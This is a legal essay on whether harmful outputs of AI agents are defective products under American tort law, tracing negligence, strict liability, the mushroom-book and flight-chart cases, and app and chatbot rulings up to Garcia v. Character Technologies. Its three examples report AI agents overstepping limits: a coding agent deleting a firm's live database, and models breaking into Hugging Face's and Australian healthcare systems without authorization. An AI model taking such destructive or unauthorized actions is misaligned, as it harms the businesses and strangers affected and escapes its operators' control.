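# Whether harmful outputs from AI agents count as defective products in tort law

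## The basic rules of tort liability and what an AI agent does

American courts have not settled whether a harmful output from an AI agent counts as a defective product in tort law, the rules under which injured people sue for compensation. An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task over several steps and acts through software, for example by sending commands, placing orders or changing files. For about sixty years, American courts have made manufacturers pay for the injuries their defective products cause, even when the victim cannot show carelessness. The early cases concerned physical goods such as bottles, tires and power tools, but an agent's output is a string of characters. Courts have long refused to treat ideas and information as products, a rule known as the information exception.

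Whether an AI agent counts as a product determines what an injured person must prove, and against whom. Suppose an agent orders the wrong dose of a drug and the patient who takes it is hospitalized. If the agent is a product, the patient must show that it was defective and that the defect caused the injury. The developer, meaning the company that builds and supplies the AI model or the agent, then owes damages even if it took every precaution. If the agent is not a product, the patient must show that someone was careless and prove what a careful company would have done differently. The careless party might be the developer or the deployer, meaning the business that uses the agent in its own service.

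For now, negligence is the safer basis for a claim. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, the Yale law professor Ramakrishnan writes that ordinary negligence is the only tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers under existing law, and that no state court has clearly resolved whether software is a product or a service.

### Tort and negligence

A tort is an act or omission that causes harm of a kind the courts will remedy. The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023) gives the example of a surgeon who amputates the wrong leg. The patient can sue for compensation, including for pain and suffering, and in exceptional cases for punitive damages. Tort law is mostly state law, and judges developed many of its principles case by case, so courts in different states can reach different conclusions about the same AI agent.

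Negligence is liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care. A plaintiff must prove four things, the first of which is a duty, meaning that the defendant owed the plaintiff some level of care. Drivers owe reasonable care to other people on the road, while doctors owe their patients the stricter standard of the medical profession. A contract can limit the duty in some cases but does not create it. An article in Lawfare explains that a company owes reasonable care to everyone its activities foreseeably put at risk, so a stranger can sue a developer whose carelessness led to physical harm or property damage.

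The plaintiff must next prove breach, the failure to take that care. The plaintiff must then prove causation, which requires that the injury would not have happened but for the breach and that the link between them is direct enough to justify holding the defendant responsible. A defendant is usually liable only for injuries it could reasonably have anticipated. Finally, the plaintiff must prove damage. Courts readily accept bodily injury and harm to property, but they are much less willing to allow negligence claims for purely financial loss, such as lost revenue.

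In AI cases, proving breach is likely to be a plaintiff's main expense. The injured person sees what the agent did, but the developer holds the records of how it trained the model, the test results, and which safeguards it considered and dropped. Ramakrishnan does not think this usually defeats a claim, because a plaintiff can probably find enough evidence to get to a jury when a model behaves outrageously. But the search is expensive and its result uncertain, which lowers the settlement a victim can expect and may deter some victims from suing. Ramakrishnan proposes letting a jury infer carelessness from an obvious malfunction, without further evidence of breach. Courts already allow a similar inference in some negligence cases.

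### Strict liability and how it came to cover products

Strict liability is liability for harm without proof that the defendant was careless. Its best-known form is product liability, the law that holds makers and sellers liable for harm caused by defective products. According to the Congressional Research Service, a plaintiff generally has to prove that the defendant sold a product and was a commercial seller of such products, that the product was already defective when sold, and that the defect injured the plaintiff.

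Under strict product liability, an injured person must prove that what injured them was a product and that it was defective, but they don't have to prove breach. A maker is therefore not liable for every injury its product causes. If a sharp kitchen knife cuts the cook, the maker owes nothing, because the knife is working as it should.

The leading case is the Supreme Court of California's *Greenman v. Yuba Power Products, Inc.* (1963). The plaintiff's wife gave him a Shopsmith, a combined saw, drill and lathe, for Christmas in 1955. Two years later, he was using it to turn a large piece of wood into a chalice when the wood flew out and hit him on the forehead. His experts testified that the set screws were inadequate because normal vibration let part of the lathe move away from the wood, and that there were better ways to fasten that part. A jury awarded him $65,000 against the manufacturer.

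The manufacturer's best argument on appeal was that Greenman had waited too long, more than ten months, to give notice of his claim. The California statute on sales required a buyer to complain of a broken warranty (a seller's promise about the goods) within a reasonable time. Nobody could tell whether the jury had relied on negligence or on warranty, so if the warranty claim was too late, the verdict might not stand. Justice Traynor, writing for a unanimous court, held that this notice rule made no sense for an injured consumer who had never dealt with the manufacturer. He also held that Greenman did not need a warranty. A manufacturer is strictly liable when it puts an article on the market, knowing that people will use it without inspecting it for defects, and a defect in it injures someone. Greenman only had to prove that he was using the machine as intended and that a defect he did not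 know about made it unsafe and injured him.

Greenman might well have won on negligence alone, since the court thought the evidence would support it. The new rule freed injured people's claims against manufacturers from the law of sales, including its contract and notice requirements. Its stated purpose was to put the cost of such injuries on the manufacturers rather than on people "who are powerless to protect themselves." To show that the law was already moving this way, Traynor listed earlier cases, all about physical things, including a grinding wheel, a vaccine, an insect spray, a surgical pin, a skirt, hair dye and an airplane.

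The rule then spread through a Restatement, a summary of judge-made law from the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and professors. The Institute writes its Restatements mainly for courts and phrases them as a judge would when announcing the rule for a case (American Law Institute, 2025). They bind no one until a court adopts them, but many courts find them highly persuasive, according to the Brooklyn Law School library's research guide. By July 2019 the Institute had counted more than 210,000 citations to them in judicial opinions.

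Section 402A of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, which the institute adopted in 1964 and published in 1965, covers anyone who sells a product whose "defective condition" makes it "unreasonably dangerous" to users or consumers, or to their property. The full text is in CALI's *Product Liability Based on Dangerous or Defective Condition*, a chapter of an open casebook. The seller must be in the business of selling such products, and the product must reach the user without substantial change. The second condition fits software poorly, because developers keep updating it and customers reconfigure it. If both conditions hold, the seller is liable for physical harm to the user or the user's property, even if the seller took all possible care and the user bought nothing from it. Most states had adopted this rule or something close to it by the mid-1970s, according to Justia's *The Expansion of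 Tort Liability in the United States*.

One reason to make even a careful company pay is that a business can usually absorb or insure against a loss more easily than the person it falls on. Pushaw, in the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, discusses a historical argument that the states moved so fast in the 1960s because they took up "enterprise liability". On that theory, which nearly all legal academics had come to support by the late 1950s, a business should bear the accident costs of its products and spread them across its customers. Traynor had given another reason in a 1944 opinion, which Ramakrishnan quotes. An injured person can hardly know the manufacturing process as well as the manufacturer does, and so is badly placed to identify what went wrong. That argument seems to apply more strongly to AI than to the lathe in Greenman's case, since his experts could take the machine apart and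 look at the screws.

The American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law Third, Torts*, whose product liability volume dates from 1998, supersedes Section 402A. It divides defects into manufacturing defects, design defects, and inadequate instructions or warnings, each with its own test. For AI, the institute's *ALI Launches Principles of the Law, Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence* (2024) announced a set of Principles rather than a Restatement. The institute addresses Principles to courts only when an area is so new that it has little established law. It scheduled a meeting on a draft for June 2026.

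### One run of an AI agent

Legal writers define agents by how little supervision they have. Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, uses the term for AI systems that operate with minimal or no human oversight, and includes those with some. For the product question the mechanics matter more. At the core of an agent is a model, a very large mathematical function that turns an input into an output. Around it sits an ordinary program, the application, which passes messages back and forth. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, the developer's technical guide to its Claude models, sets out the usual cycle:

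1. The application sends the model an instruction, together with a list of the tools available and the form that each tool's inputs must take.
2. The model returns an output. It may contain text for a person, a tool call, or both. A tool call is an output that another program executes: it consists of the name of a tool and the values to run it with.
3. The application reads the tool call and runs the operation, which might be a database query, a web request or a change to a file.
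4. The application sends the result back to the model, along with the earlier messages.
5. The model returns another output, and the cycle repeats until an output arrives with no further tool call for the application to run. Usually that output is the final answer.

Anthropic's *Handle tool calls* gives an example with both kinds of output. A user asks about the weather in San Francisco. The model replies with a sentence telling the user that it will check, and a call to a tool named "get_weather" that specifies the city and the temperature unit. The user reads the sentence, while the application executes the call and sends back "15 degrees". The model then reports the temperature in a sentence.

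The difference between an agent's sentence and its tool call matters legally when the call goes to a pharmacy instead of a weather service. The sentence might tell the patient that a refill is on its way, while the call contains the drug, strength and quantity. A patient who sees the wrong strength in the sentence can question it and call a doctor. If the error is only in the call, the pharmacy's software receives a wrong order even though the sentence may be correct, and the patient may learn of the error from the label or the side effects. A deployer can add a human check between steps 2 and 3, but the cycle doesn't require one.

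According to Anthropic's guide, "The model never runs anything on its own." A developer's lawyer could cite that line to argue that the company supplied text and somebody else's program did the damage. A plaintiff's lawyer could make equally good use of the guide's description of a model with tools as "less like a text generator and more like a function you call".

Most tools that Anthropic's models use run on the customer's side, in code the customer wrote. For some common operations, such as running commands or controlling a browser, Anthropic publishes the format of the call and trains the model on it, but the customer's application still executes the call. For web search and a few other tools, Anthropic's servers run the code, and the customer sees the results afterward. To identify the right defendant, a plaintiff would need to know which arrangement was in use.

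The results an AI agent gets back from its actions matter as much as its instructions, because each result becomes part of the input for the next output. A wrong entry in a pharmacy's database can therefore lead to a wrong order two steps later, even if the model has no fault. But the application has to resend the earlier messages on every round, so a step-by-step record exists at least while the run lasts. If someone keeps that record, a court should find it easier to trace what happened than it would with most human mistakes.

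### Three examples

Three invented cases, each with a counterpart in the news of 2026, put different parts of these rules under strain.

In example A, an assistant reorders a patient's medicine at the wrong dose, and the medicine injures the patient. Utah already lets AI handle some refills without a human. Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reported that state officials waived the rules that stop AI programs from handling prescriptions, and that the federal Food and Drug Administration signaled that it did not plan to intervene. Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) describes the pilot, in which patients pay the AI service Doctronic $4 to renew any of about 190 medicines. Doctronic's physicians check the first 250 requests in each group of medicines before anything goes out and the next 1,000 afterward. After that, the system works alone unless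 its own rules call for a clinician. Of 2,317 requests from January through September, the AI completed fewer than 600, and the company reports no adverse events. Tort law handles bodily injury more easily than any other kind of harm, so the question in example A is whether the wrong order is a faulty product or mistaken information.

In example B, a coding agent working on a client firm's software deletes the live database that the firm's business runs on. *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database — Then Apologized* (Mallett, 2026) reports that in April 2026 the coding agent Cursor did this to a company in nine seconds and then produced an apology. Its outputs included both the command that deleted the database and the apology, which was text for a person to read. No one is physically hurt in example B, and several businesses may have contributed to the agent, so the example raises the question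 of which losses a victim can recover and from which company.

In Example C, an agent pursuing a task enters a stranger's server and copies data without being told to. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that the company's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and code, during a security test in July. Ghoshal's *Wait, AI is hacking government networks now?* (2026) reports that in September the Australian prime minister announced that a model operated by OpenAI had gained unauthorized access to the country's healthcare systems. Such cases raise the questions of whether a break-in that no one ordered is a defect in the agent, and whether a victim who never bought or used the agent can rely on product liability. Herbosch argues that liability rules have to deal with both victims who chose to use an AI system and those who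 had no say. The Hugging Face case is further complicated because section 402A applies to sellers, and the main model involved was for internal research only.

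## Why courts treat a faulty chart as a product and a mistaken book as information

American courts worked out the difference between a faulty product and mistaken information in cases about printed paper. In 1991 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, held that a guidebook whose readers ate deadly mushrooms was not a product under strict liability law. In the ten years before that, several courts, including the Ninth Circuit, had treated flight charts as products after fatal crashes. The Ninth Circuit's explanation of the difference is not fully convincing, which matters for AI agents because courts will have to apply the distinction to outputs that are not on paper.

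### The mushroom encyclopedia

Judge Sneed wrote the leading opinion on the information exception in *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991). Two mushroom enthusiasts had bought *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms*, a guide to finding, collecting and cooking mushrooms. In 1988 they went picking, relied on the book's descriptions to decide which mushrooms were safe, and cooked and ate them. Both became critically ill and needed liver transplants. Kaner (1996), in *Liability for Defective Content*, adds that one of the mushrooms was a death cap and that the medical bills were about $400,000.

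They sued Putnam, the American publisher, which had neither written nor edited the book. Putnam had bought finished copies (10,000, according to Kaner) from a British publisher and added its own label and some flyleaf text, in which it promised that readers would be able to identify particular mushrooms "at a glance". The trial judge ruled for Putnam without a trial, and the Ninth Circuit, applying California law, agreed.

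Sneed first separated the book's paper from its contents. The paper and print of a volume of Shakespeare's sonnets may be a product, he wrote, but the ideas and expression in it are not. On that view, a reader hurt when a heavy binding falls apart might sue over a defective product, but a reader hurt by following bad advice in the text cannot. Sneed also noted that the examples in the commentary to Section 402A, such as tires, cars and insecticide, are all physical items, and he found no sign that the American Law Institute wanted the rule to extend beyond them.

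Sneed's weightier argument was that strict liability would deter speech. Society accepts that strict liability for power tools may discourage some innovation, he reasoned, but strict liability for words would hold people liable for ideas they had put forward with all possible care, and some of them would choose not to publish. He borrowed an example from a New York court, which had asked whether any author would still want to write about cutting trees or keeping bees under such a rule.

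The plaintiffs proposed a narrower rule to address this worry. Strict liability would cover only books that teach a physical activity and that people use while doing something inherently dangerous, such as a guide to picking wild mushrooms. Sneed called the limit "illusory" because ideas are so often tied to a proposed action. He did not see how a court could apply strict liability to a book on exercising properly but not to one on living a good life.

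A plaintiff who loses on strict liability can normally still claim negligence, but these plaintiffs lost on that too. Sneed held that a publisher has no duty to investigate whether its books are accurate. A publisher can take on such a duty by giving a guarantee. In an earlier California case, the owner of *Good Housekeeping* could be held liable to a buyer who said that shoes carrying the magazine's seal of approval were dangerously slippery. Putnam had given no such guarantee. It also had no duty to warn readers that the book might be incomplete, since it could not have known what to warn about without checking the text.

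This part of the ruling protects publishers more than authors. Kaner reports that courts dismissed claims against the publishers of a tool-making manual and a nursing textbook but let the claims against the authors go forward. So a person who writes dangerous instructions may still face a negligence suit.

### Four charts and four crashes

Jeppesen, a company that makes navigation charts for pilots, was the defendant in all four leading chart cases. Its approach charts show pilots who cannot see the ground how to descend to a runway, including the minimum altitude at each stage. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) designs each approach procedure and publishes it as a table with notes, which Jeppesen turns into a diagram.

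In *Aetna Casualty and Surety Company v. Jeppesen Company*, nobody disputed the figures on the chart. On November 15, 1964, a Bonanza Airlines plane flew into rising ground in snow while approaching Las Vegas. According to Aviation Safety Network's *Accident Fairchild F-27A N745L, Sunday 15 November 1964*, it hit the ground at 3,575 feet, where it should have been at 4,300. The chart showed the approach from above and from the side. The trial judge, Hall, found that the scales of the two drawings differed by five to one, although on most of the airline's other charts the two scales were about the same. The pilots had never used this chart before and had to read it by a single red light while flying over mountains in the dark.

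Hall held that the chart was defective even though its numbers were right, because a chart had to be "quickly legible and instantly understandable" and this one was not. He put 80 percent of the fault on Jeppesen and 20 percent on the airline, which had done nothing to ensure that its pilots noticed new charts. According to Quimbee's case summary, *Aetna Casualty & Surety Co. v. Jeppesen & Co*, Jeppesen argued that pilots never assumed the two scales would match. In 1981 the Ninth Circuit reversed the judgment for the airline's insurer but treated the chart as a product, and later courts have cited the case on that point.

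The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York and Connecticut, gave fuller reasons in *Saloomey v. Jeppesen & Co.* (1983). Jeppesen's chart of the Washington area wrongly had "ILS" next to the airport at Martinsburg, West Virginia, meaning that the airport had a full instrument landing system. A full system has one radio beam to keep the plane in line with the runway and another to guide its descent, but Martinsburg had only the first. An off-duty airline captain, flying his own small plane with his father and six-year-old son, asked the controllers for an ILS landing. The plane hit a ridge almost exactly in line with the runway, and all three died.

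A jury found Jeppesen liable for negligence, breach of warranty and a defective product. Jeppesen argued on appeal that it provided a service, which would have defeated the product claim. Judge Davis rejected this because the company mass-produced its charts and did not tailor them to the pilot's needs. An architect's plans for a single client might be different. Davis added that Jeppesen could insure against accidents and treat the premiums as a cost of production, which is the enterprise liability argument again. He also observed that the Ninth Circuit had only assumed "without discussion" in *Aetna* that a chart is a product.

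*Brocklesby v. United States* (1985) went further, because much of the fault lay in the government's procedure, not in Jeppesen's drawing of it. In September 1973 a World Airways cargo plane flew into Mount Dutton, near Cold Bay in Alaska, killing all six people aboard. This account comes from Judge Futey's opinion in *Jeppesen Sanderson, Inc. v. United States*, a later case about whether the government should reimburse the company. The FAA employee who designed the procedure had included a curved route that would have kept arriving planes at or above 8,000 feet, well above the mountain, but a superior deleted it. The plaintiffs' own pilot expert testified: "It's a good chart. It's just incomplete." Futey also found substantial evidence that Jeppesen had left off a restriction on using the airport's radio beacon at low altitudes. After a 49-day trial, the jury awarded $11.63 million against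 Jeppesen.

On appeal, Jeppesen argued that strict liability would be unfair because it had only copied a government regulation, and had copied it correctly. The Ninth Circuit upheld the verdict in an opinion by Beezer (1985). *Spatial Products* (2008), a blog post that quotes the opinion, gives two reasons. First, Jeppesen had turned the government's text into a picture and represented that the picture contained everything a pilot needed. Second, Jeppesen told employees in its own manual to research each procedure for validity and completeness, so it had some chance of catching the mistake. Congress later softened the result. Under federal regulations (eCFR), a publisher that incurs liability for a chart accurately showing a defective FAA procedure can seek reimbursement from the government.

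The fourth case came from a California state court. In December 1972, a business jet owned by the Fluor Corporation hit Johnson Hill, near Adirondack Airport in New York, on a snowy night. In *Fluor Corp. v. Jeppesen & Co*, Judge Gates (1985) explained that Jeppesen's approach chart omitted Johnson Hill, the highest point in the area at 2,257 feet, but showed a 1,991-foot hill less than half a mile away. The plane was at about 2,140 feet, high enough to clear the hill on the chart. Under Jeppesen's manual, staff were supposed to show the highest points if there was no room for all of them.

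The trial judge in *Fluor* had called the chart a product but refused to let the jury consider strict liability, which he thought applied only to things that are physically dangerous in themselves, such as explosives. Gates held that this was wrong. He also thought courts should decide what counts as a product by looking to the purposes of strict liability, not to a dictionary. Those purposes were to protect people who cannot protect themselves and to spread the cost of their injuries, and both applied to pilots and their passengers.

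*Fluor* left open whether Jeppesen was liable. The jury had found that the crew was negligent for flying below the permitted minimum height, and that Jeppesen was not negligent. Gates sent the case back because a careful company can still sell a defective chart, and because the jury might have found it foreseeable that a pilot would break the height rule in bad weather. Even if Jeppesen was liable, the crew's negligence could have reduced Fluor's damages.

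### The compass and the book about the compass

The mushroom hunters in *Winter* relied on these cases to argue that their encyclopedia was like a flight chart, because both depict natural features and people use both during a hazardous activity. Sneed found this argument stronger than the one about how-to books, but it did not persuade him. He wrote that a chart is a highly technical tool, most like a compass. The encyclopedia was more like a book about how to use a compass, which is "pure thought and expression".

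He added that software might also be comparable to a chart if it fails to produce the result it was designed for. He did not elaborate, and the remark does not bind later courts because it was not needed to decide a case about a book. Plaintiffs with claims about software can still cite it as support.

*Fluor* was awkward for Sneed because Gates had written that a sheet of paper can be lethal without being dangerous in itself. Sneed replied in a footnote that a compass could injure its owner by exploding in the owner's hand or by malfunctioning and leading the owner over a cliff. Product liability covers both, because the injury does not have to come from a physical impact with the product. He read *Fluor* as saying only that a chart can hurt people in the second way. He treated liability for ideas, which have no physical properties, as a separate question.

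The comparison is weak. A compass gives a wrong direction because something physical has gone wrong, such as a sticking needle, but the chart of Martinsburg was physically sound. Its only fault was that the letters "ILS" were untrue. Physically, a false statement about a landing system is hard to distinguish from a false statement about a mushroom. Sneed's footnote shows that a product can injure people by misleading them, but not why a misleading chart is a product and a misleading book is not.

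The American Law Institute included the distinction in its 1998 Restatement. Section 19 defines a product as "tangible personal property distributed commercially for use or consumption". Other things, such as electricity, are products when they are distributed and used in a sufficiently similar way to tangible personal property. Services are not products. Comment d to the section approves of courts' refusal to impose strict liability when the plaintiff's complaint is about the information and not the physical medium. In a case that the American Law Institute reports, a federal appeals court applied the Restatement's definition because New Jersey's product liability statute does not define "product".

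If a court took that passage of comment d literally, it would have to reject most of the chart claims, because the families in *Saloomey* were complaining about the information in the chart, not the paper it was printed on. The sentence about electricity gives courts more room to allow them. Bexis (2023), a product liability defense blogger, surveyed the law state by state and concluded that the great majority of decisions deny product status to anything neither tangible nor closely analogous to a physical product. But Bexis also reports that a federal court has read section 19 to allow strict liability for intangible things in unusual circumstances, with maps and electricity as the examples.

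### Which reasons explain the results

Sneed and the Restatement both start from tangibility, which is the weakest explanation. The encyclopedia in *Winter* was as tangible as any of the charts. If only the part of the object that caused the harm counts, *Saloomey* and *Fluor* are no different from *Winter*, because that part was false or missing information in all three. *Aetna* fits the tangibility theory better because the fault was in how Jeppesen had drawn the chart, and a badly drawn chart is a little like a badly marked dial. *Brocklesby* doesn't fit at all, because the government's procedure already lacked the route before Jeppesen drew the chart.

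*Walter v. Bauer*, a New York case that Sneed cites, shows how far courts have had to stretch the distinction between products and information. A student was hurt while doing a science project from a textbook. The court held that the book was not defective because books are meant to be read, and reading it had not injured the student. By the same reasoning, no flight chart could be defective, since charts are also meant to be read and reading one does not injure a pilot.

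In *Saloomey*, Davis treated Jeppesen's charts as products because they were mass-produced. Mass production distinguishes a chart from advice that a professional prepares for one client, which answers Jeppesen's objection that it sold a service. But it doesn't explain the information exception, because publishers mass-produce books too, and Putnam's 10,000 copies were no more tailored to their readers than Jeppesen's charts were. Courts also refused to apply strict liability to the mass-produced diet book in *Smith v. Linn*, whose reader died of complications from the diet, and to the magazine in *Herceg v. Hustler*, whose reader died imitating a sexual practice described in an article.

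Sneed's emphasis on technical tools does somewhat better. It separates the magazine article from the approach chart, as most people would, but the cases in between are harder. The nursing textbook in *Jones v. J.B. Lippincott Co.* was a technical work for people training in a profession, yet a student who injured herself using a constipation remedy from the book could not rely on strict liability. Descriptions that distinguish an edible mushroom from a deadly one are arguably technical data too. Investors who relied on inaccurate financial publications also lost in the Second Circuit, which had decided *Saloomey* six years earlier. Their loss was only financial, however, and the publisher had said that it could not guarantee the accuracy of its figures.

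Users of the charts had little chance to check them, unlike readers of most of the books. Jeppesen's president agreed at the *Fluor* trial that the charts must be completely accurate because "conditions outside of the cockpit are blind". The pilots approaching Las Vegas could not stop in the air to compare the two drawings, whereas a mushroom picker can stop and consult a second book, and a nursing student can ask a doctor. Kaner explains the chart cases in much the same way, arguing that a publisher has to get the information right if it knows that people will have little or nothing else to go on and that errors could kill them. Kaner's other example is a printed warning label that should have said "flammable" and did not. The label contains only words, but the person handling the container has no practical way to test them.

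A 2023 ruling by the Supreme Court of Alabama, which Bexis describes, fits this explanation. The court held that the creator of an electronic protocol for heart tests owed no duty to a patient who underwent one, because the patient's own doctors were responsible for interpreting the results. That was a negligence case, so it did not directly address what counts as a product. But it suggests that courts are less willing to blame the supplier of information when someone between the supplier and the victim has the time and training to question it.

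Reliance is also an imperfect explanation. Pilots are trained professionals with altimeters, radios and air traffic controllers, so in some ways they can check more than a hobbyist with a field guide can. The *Fluor* jury blamed the crew entirely, and the *Saloomey* jury found the pilot negligent but did not find that his negligence caused the crash. The mushroom hunters had time to check, but they were not experts, and the book's flyleaf said a glance would be enough. The student in *Walter* presumably had even less reason to doubt a textbook. Sneed considered a similar rule, strict liability for instructions that people follow during dangerous activities, and rejected it as unworkable.

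He turned it down to protect free expression, which is the best explanation of the book cases. It accounts for the diet book, the textbooks and the magazine, and it is the only one of these reasons that also explains why Putnam had no duty to check its facts. Kaner lists some of the harms such a duty would cause. Newspapers would have to delay the news while they verified every article, new writers would find it harder to get published, and a political or religious group could bankrupt a publisher with lawsuits over alleged mistakes. Liability for flight charts seems unlikely to cause similar harms. Jeppesen would probably keep drawing them and raise its prices, and because the charts record facts such as the height of Johnson Hill, nobody would lose access to an unpopular opinion.

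But a false statement about a poisonous mushroom is a factual error, just like a false statement about a hill, and neither is an unpopular opinion. If courts cared only about protecting ideas, they could protect the ideas in a book and still hold the publisher liable for its factual errors. Sneed answers, in effect, that judges cannot separate the two without frightening authors whose work would not come close to creating liability. That is a reasonable argument for a broad exception, but such an exception also covers many statements that have little to do with the exchange of ideas, only because they appear in a book. A chart has no surrounding discussion of ideas that would need this protection.

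The two defendants also handled other people's material differently. Putnam resold a finished book and did not claim to have checked it. Jeppesen redrew the government's text as a chart and presented it as complete, and its employees had instructions to look for errors. This difference seems to have mattered in *Brocklesby*, and it helps to explain why Jeppesen was liable for the FAA's mistake while Putnam was not liable for the mistakes of two British authors. But it is a better reason for finding a duty of care than for calling something a product, since under strict liability a shop can be liable for selling a defective power tool in a sealed box that it never inspected.

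*Defective Information* (Reutiman, 2012), a student note in a Cornell law journal, concludes that courts should stop asking whether information is a product. They should treat the information in a physical object as part of that object, then decide whether the seller owed the injured person a duty, taking free speech into account. Reutiman expects judges would still dismiss most such claims before trial, so Putnam would probably have won anyway. The advantage is that courts would have to state their real reason, whether the danger to free speech or the reader's ability to check the information, instead of relying on the difference between paper and ideas.

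Courts have not adopted that approach and still ask first whether the thing is tangible. A lawyer who wants to extend strict liability to something new therefore has to rely more on the results of the chart cases than on the rule courts state. The argument is strongest where the user cannot check the information and liability would not suppress anyone's ideas. A tool call, which software executes without anyone having to read it, seems to meet both conditions, but it is even less tangible than a chart.

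## How courts have classified software, apps and chatbots

Several courts have rejected, in only a few lines, product liability claims about apps. Since 2022, other courts have asked whether the feature a plaintiff blames resembles a physical product, which lawyers call the defect-specific approach. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida used similar reasoning to let a mother bring product liability claims against a chatbot's developer.

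Most of these rulings were on motions to dismiss. At that stage, the judge assumes the facts in the complaint are true and decides only whether they would support a valid claim. A plaintiff who survives the motion can continue the case and demand documents from the defendant, but has not yet proved that the app was defective or injured anyone.

### The early refusals

A software company can argue in several ways that it did not sell a product. It usually licenses its program and keeps ownership, so it can say that it sold nothing. It can also argue that the program is not a product because it is intangible. If the program runs on the company's own servers, the company can call it a service, which the 1998 Restatement does not count as a product.

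A federal appeals court has ruled that a risk-scoring algorithm is not a product, partly because it is intangible. A man whom a New Jersey court had released days earlier to await trial allegedly murdered June Rodgers's son. Rodgers sued the foundation responsible for the Public Safety Assessment, a model the state's courts used to estimate the risk of releasing a defendant. In *June Rodgers v. Christopher Christie*, Judge Krause (2020) upheld the dismissal of the suit for the Third Circuit, which covers New Jersey and nearby states. The foundation did not distribute the model commercially, and the model supplied information and recommendations, which Krause did not consider even remotely like tangible property. She added that strict liability for distributing ideas would raise serious First Amendment concerns, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *An Algorithm for Predicting Recidivism Isn't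 a Product for Products Liability Purposes*. Sneed had made the same argument about the mushroom book.

The Third Circuit labeled its opinion in *Rodgers* non-precedential, so it does not bind later courts. The facts also limit its reach. A judge decided on release after the score was produced, so Krause did not have to consider a score that takes effect without anyone reading it.

Other courts have classified apps as services. Judge Gonzalez Rogers reviewed their decisions in the Northern District of California's *In re Social Media Adolescent Addiction* (2023) and found little or no reasoning in them. One court had called Airbnb "more akin to a service than a product" without saying why. In *Jacobs v. Meta* (2023), a California trial judge relied on that decision to reach the same conclusion about Facebook. Another court classified a jail's health-record system as a service by citing a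 decision about an online strategy game.

*Jacobs* was also a narrow ruling, because the judge classified Facebook as a whole, as a platform that connects its users, and did not consider whether its newsfeed or recommendation algorithms might be products.

### One feature at a time

In *Brookes v. Lyft* (2022), a Florida trial court rejected the argument that Lyft's app was a service rather than a product. A Lyft driver had hit the plaintiff, who claimed that the app was defective because it got drivers into the habit of checking it constantly, even while driving. The judge distinguished the app, which Lyft had designed and distributed, from the ideas and expressions in it, and held that the app was a product for claims about its own defects. The judge ruled on Lyft's request for summary judgment after both sides had gathered evidence, so the ruling rests on more than the plaintiff's allegations.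 The judge did not decide whether the app was defective.

Gonzalez Rogers considered *Brookes* the closest precedent for the much larger dispute before her. Hundreds of plaintiffs had sued the companies behind Facebook, Instagram, YouTube, TikTok and Snapchat, claiming that they had designed the apps to addict children and had damaged the children's mental health. The companies argued that the apps were services, and the plaintiffs argued that they were products. She criticized both sides for their "all or nothing" approach.

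The plaintiffs' general arguments did not persuade the judge. They said the apps were tangible because they buzz and vibrate, but she replied that the phone vibrates, not the app. They pointed out that the companies employ "product managers", but she treated that as a label that did not settle the question. They also compared downloading an app to buying a container from the Container Store, and she could not see what the comparison was meant to show. She dismissed all the product claims under Ohio law because Ohio's statute covers only tangible things.

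The plaintiffs had a more serious argument based on the Uniform Commercial Code, the model for state laws on sales. Courts have treated some mass-market software as "goods" under the Code, and the notes to the 1998 Restatement suggest that judges might look to the Code for guidance. But the cases the plaintiffs cited dated from the 1980s, were about contracts, and typically involved packages that included hardware. Gonzalez Rogers accepted that the comparison might work with better authority. Courts classify software inside a machine more easily. She cited a 2021 decision in which a federal court in Michigan treated the program controlling an assembly line as part of the line, and so as a product.

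She then went through the features that the plaintiffs said were faulty. For each, she considered whether it resembled something tangible and whether the complaint was really about ideas or content:

- Weak age checks and parental controls resembled missing locks on medicine bottles and televisions.
- The lack of limits on screen time resembled a missing timer or alarm.
- Obstacles to deleting an account had nothing to do with content. They were not a service either, because users delete accounts themselves, without help from an employee.
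- Filters that alter a user's appearance were tools, a word the companies had used in their own brief.
- The failure to label edited photos was a closer question, since a label depends on what is in the photo, but she let the claim proceed.
- Making people log in before they could report child sexual abuse material was a matter of design.

Every feature on this list passed, but the physical comparisons seem to matter less than the question about content. The Restatement's comparison is about how people distribute and use a thing. An app's timer and a kitchen timer both count minutes, but that does not mean they reach their users in the same way. Gonzalez Rogers offered no physical comparison for deleting accounts or reporting abuse. All the features on the list, however, would work the same way whatever people posted.

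Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 kept the features most closely tied to content from reaching this test. The statute stops courts from treating an online service as the publisher of material that someone else supplied, and Gonzalez Rogers held that it barred the claims about recommendation algorithms. It does not cover a company's own design. In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), the Ninth Circuit allowed a negligence claim over Snapchat's Speed Filter, which let users display their real-life speed on a photo or video. The plaintiffs said that the filter and the app's reward system together encouraged dangerous driving. Snap could not rely on Section 230 because the claim did not depend on anything a user had posted.

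Rulings on Uber's app show that assessing an app as a whole or by its individual features can affect whether product claims proceed. In 2020, a California trial court held that the app was not a product, partly because passengers use it to obtain a service. In 2024, in the federal litigation over sexual assaults by Uber drivers, Judge Breyer of the Northern District of California considered individual safety features and allowed some product claims to go forward.

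### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Judge Conway of the Middle District of Florida issued the first major ruling on a chatbot in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* (2025). The following facts come from Megan Garcia's complaint, which Conway had to accept as true. Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas developed a conversational model called LaMDA at Google. In 2021 Google refused to release it to the public, citing the company's safety and fairness policies. Google employees had warned that users would read too much meaning into such a model's text. The two engineers left that November and founded Character Technologies.

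The app Character A.I. lets people chat with fictional figures, celebrities and characters that users define. The complaint describes design choices that make the characters seem human. An ellipsis appears while a character is "typing", the characters stutter and say "Uhm", and many insist, when asked, that they are real people. Before August 2024, the app was rated suitable for children aged twelve and over.

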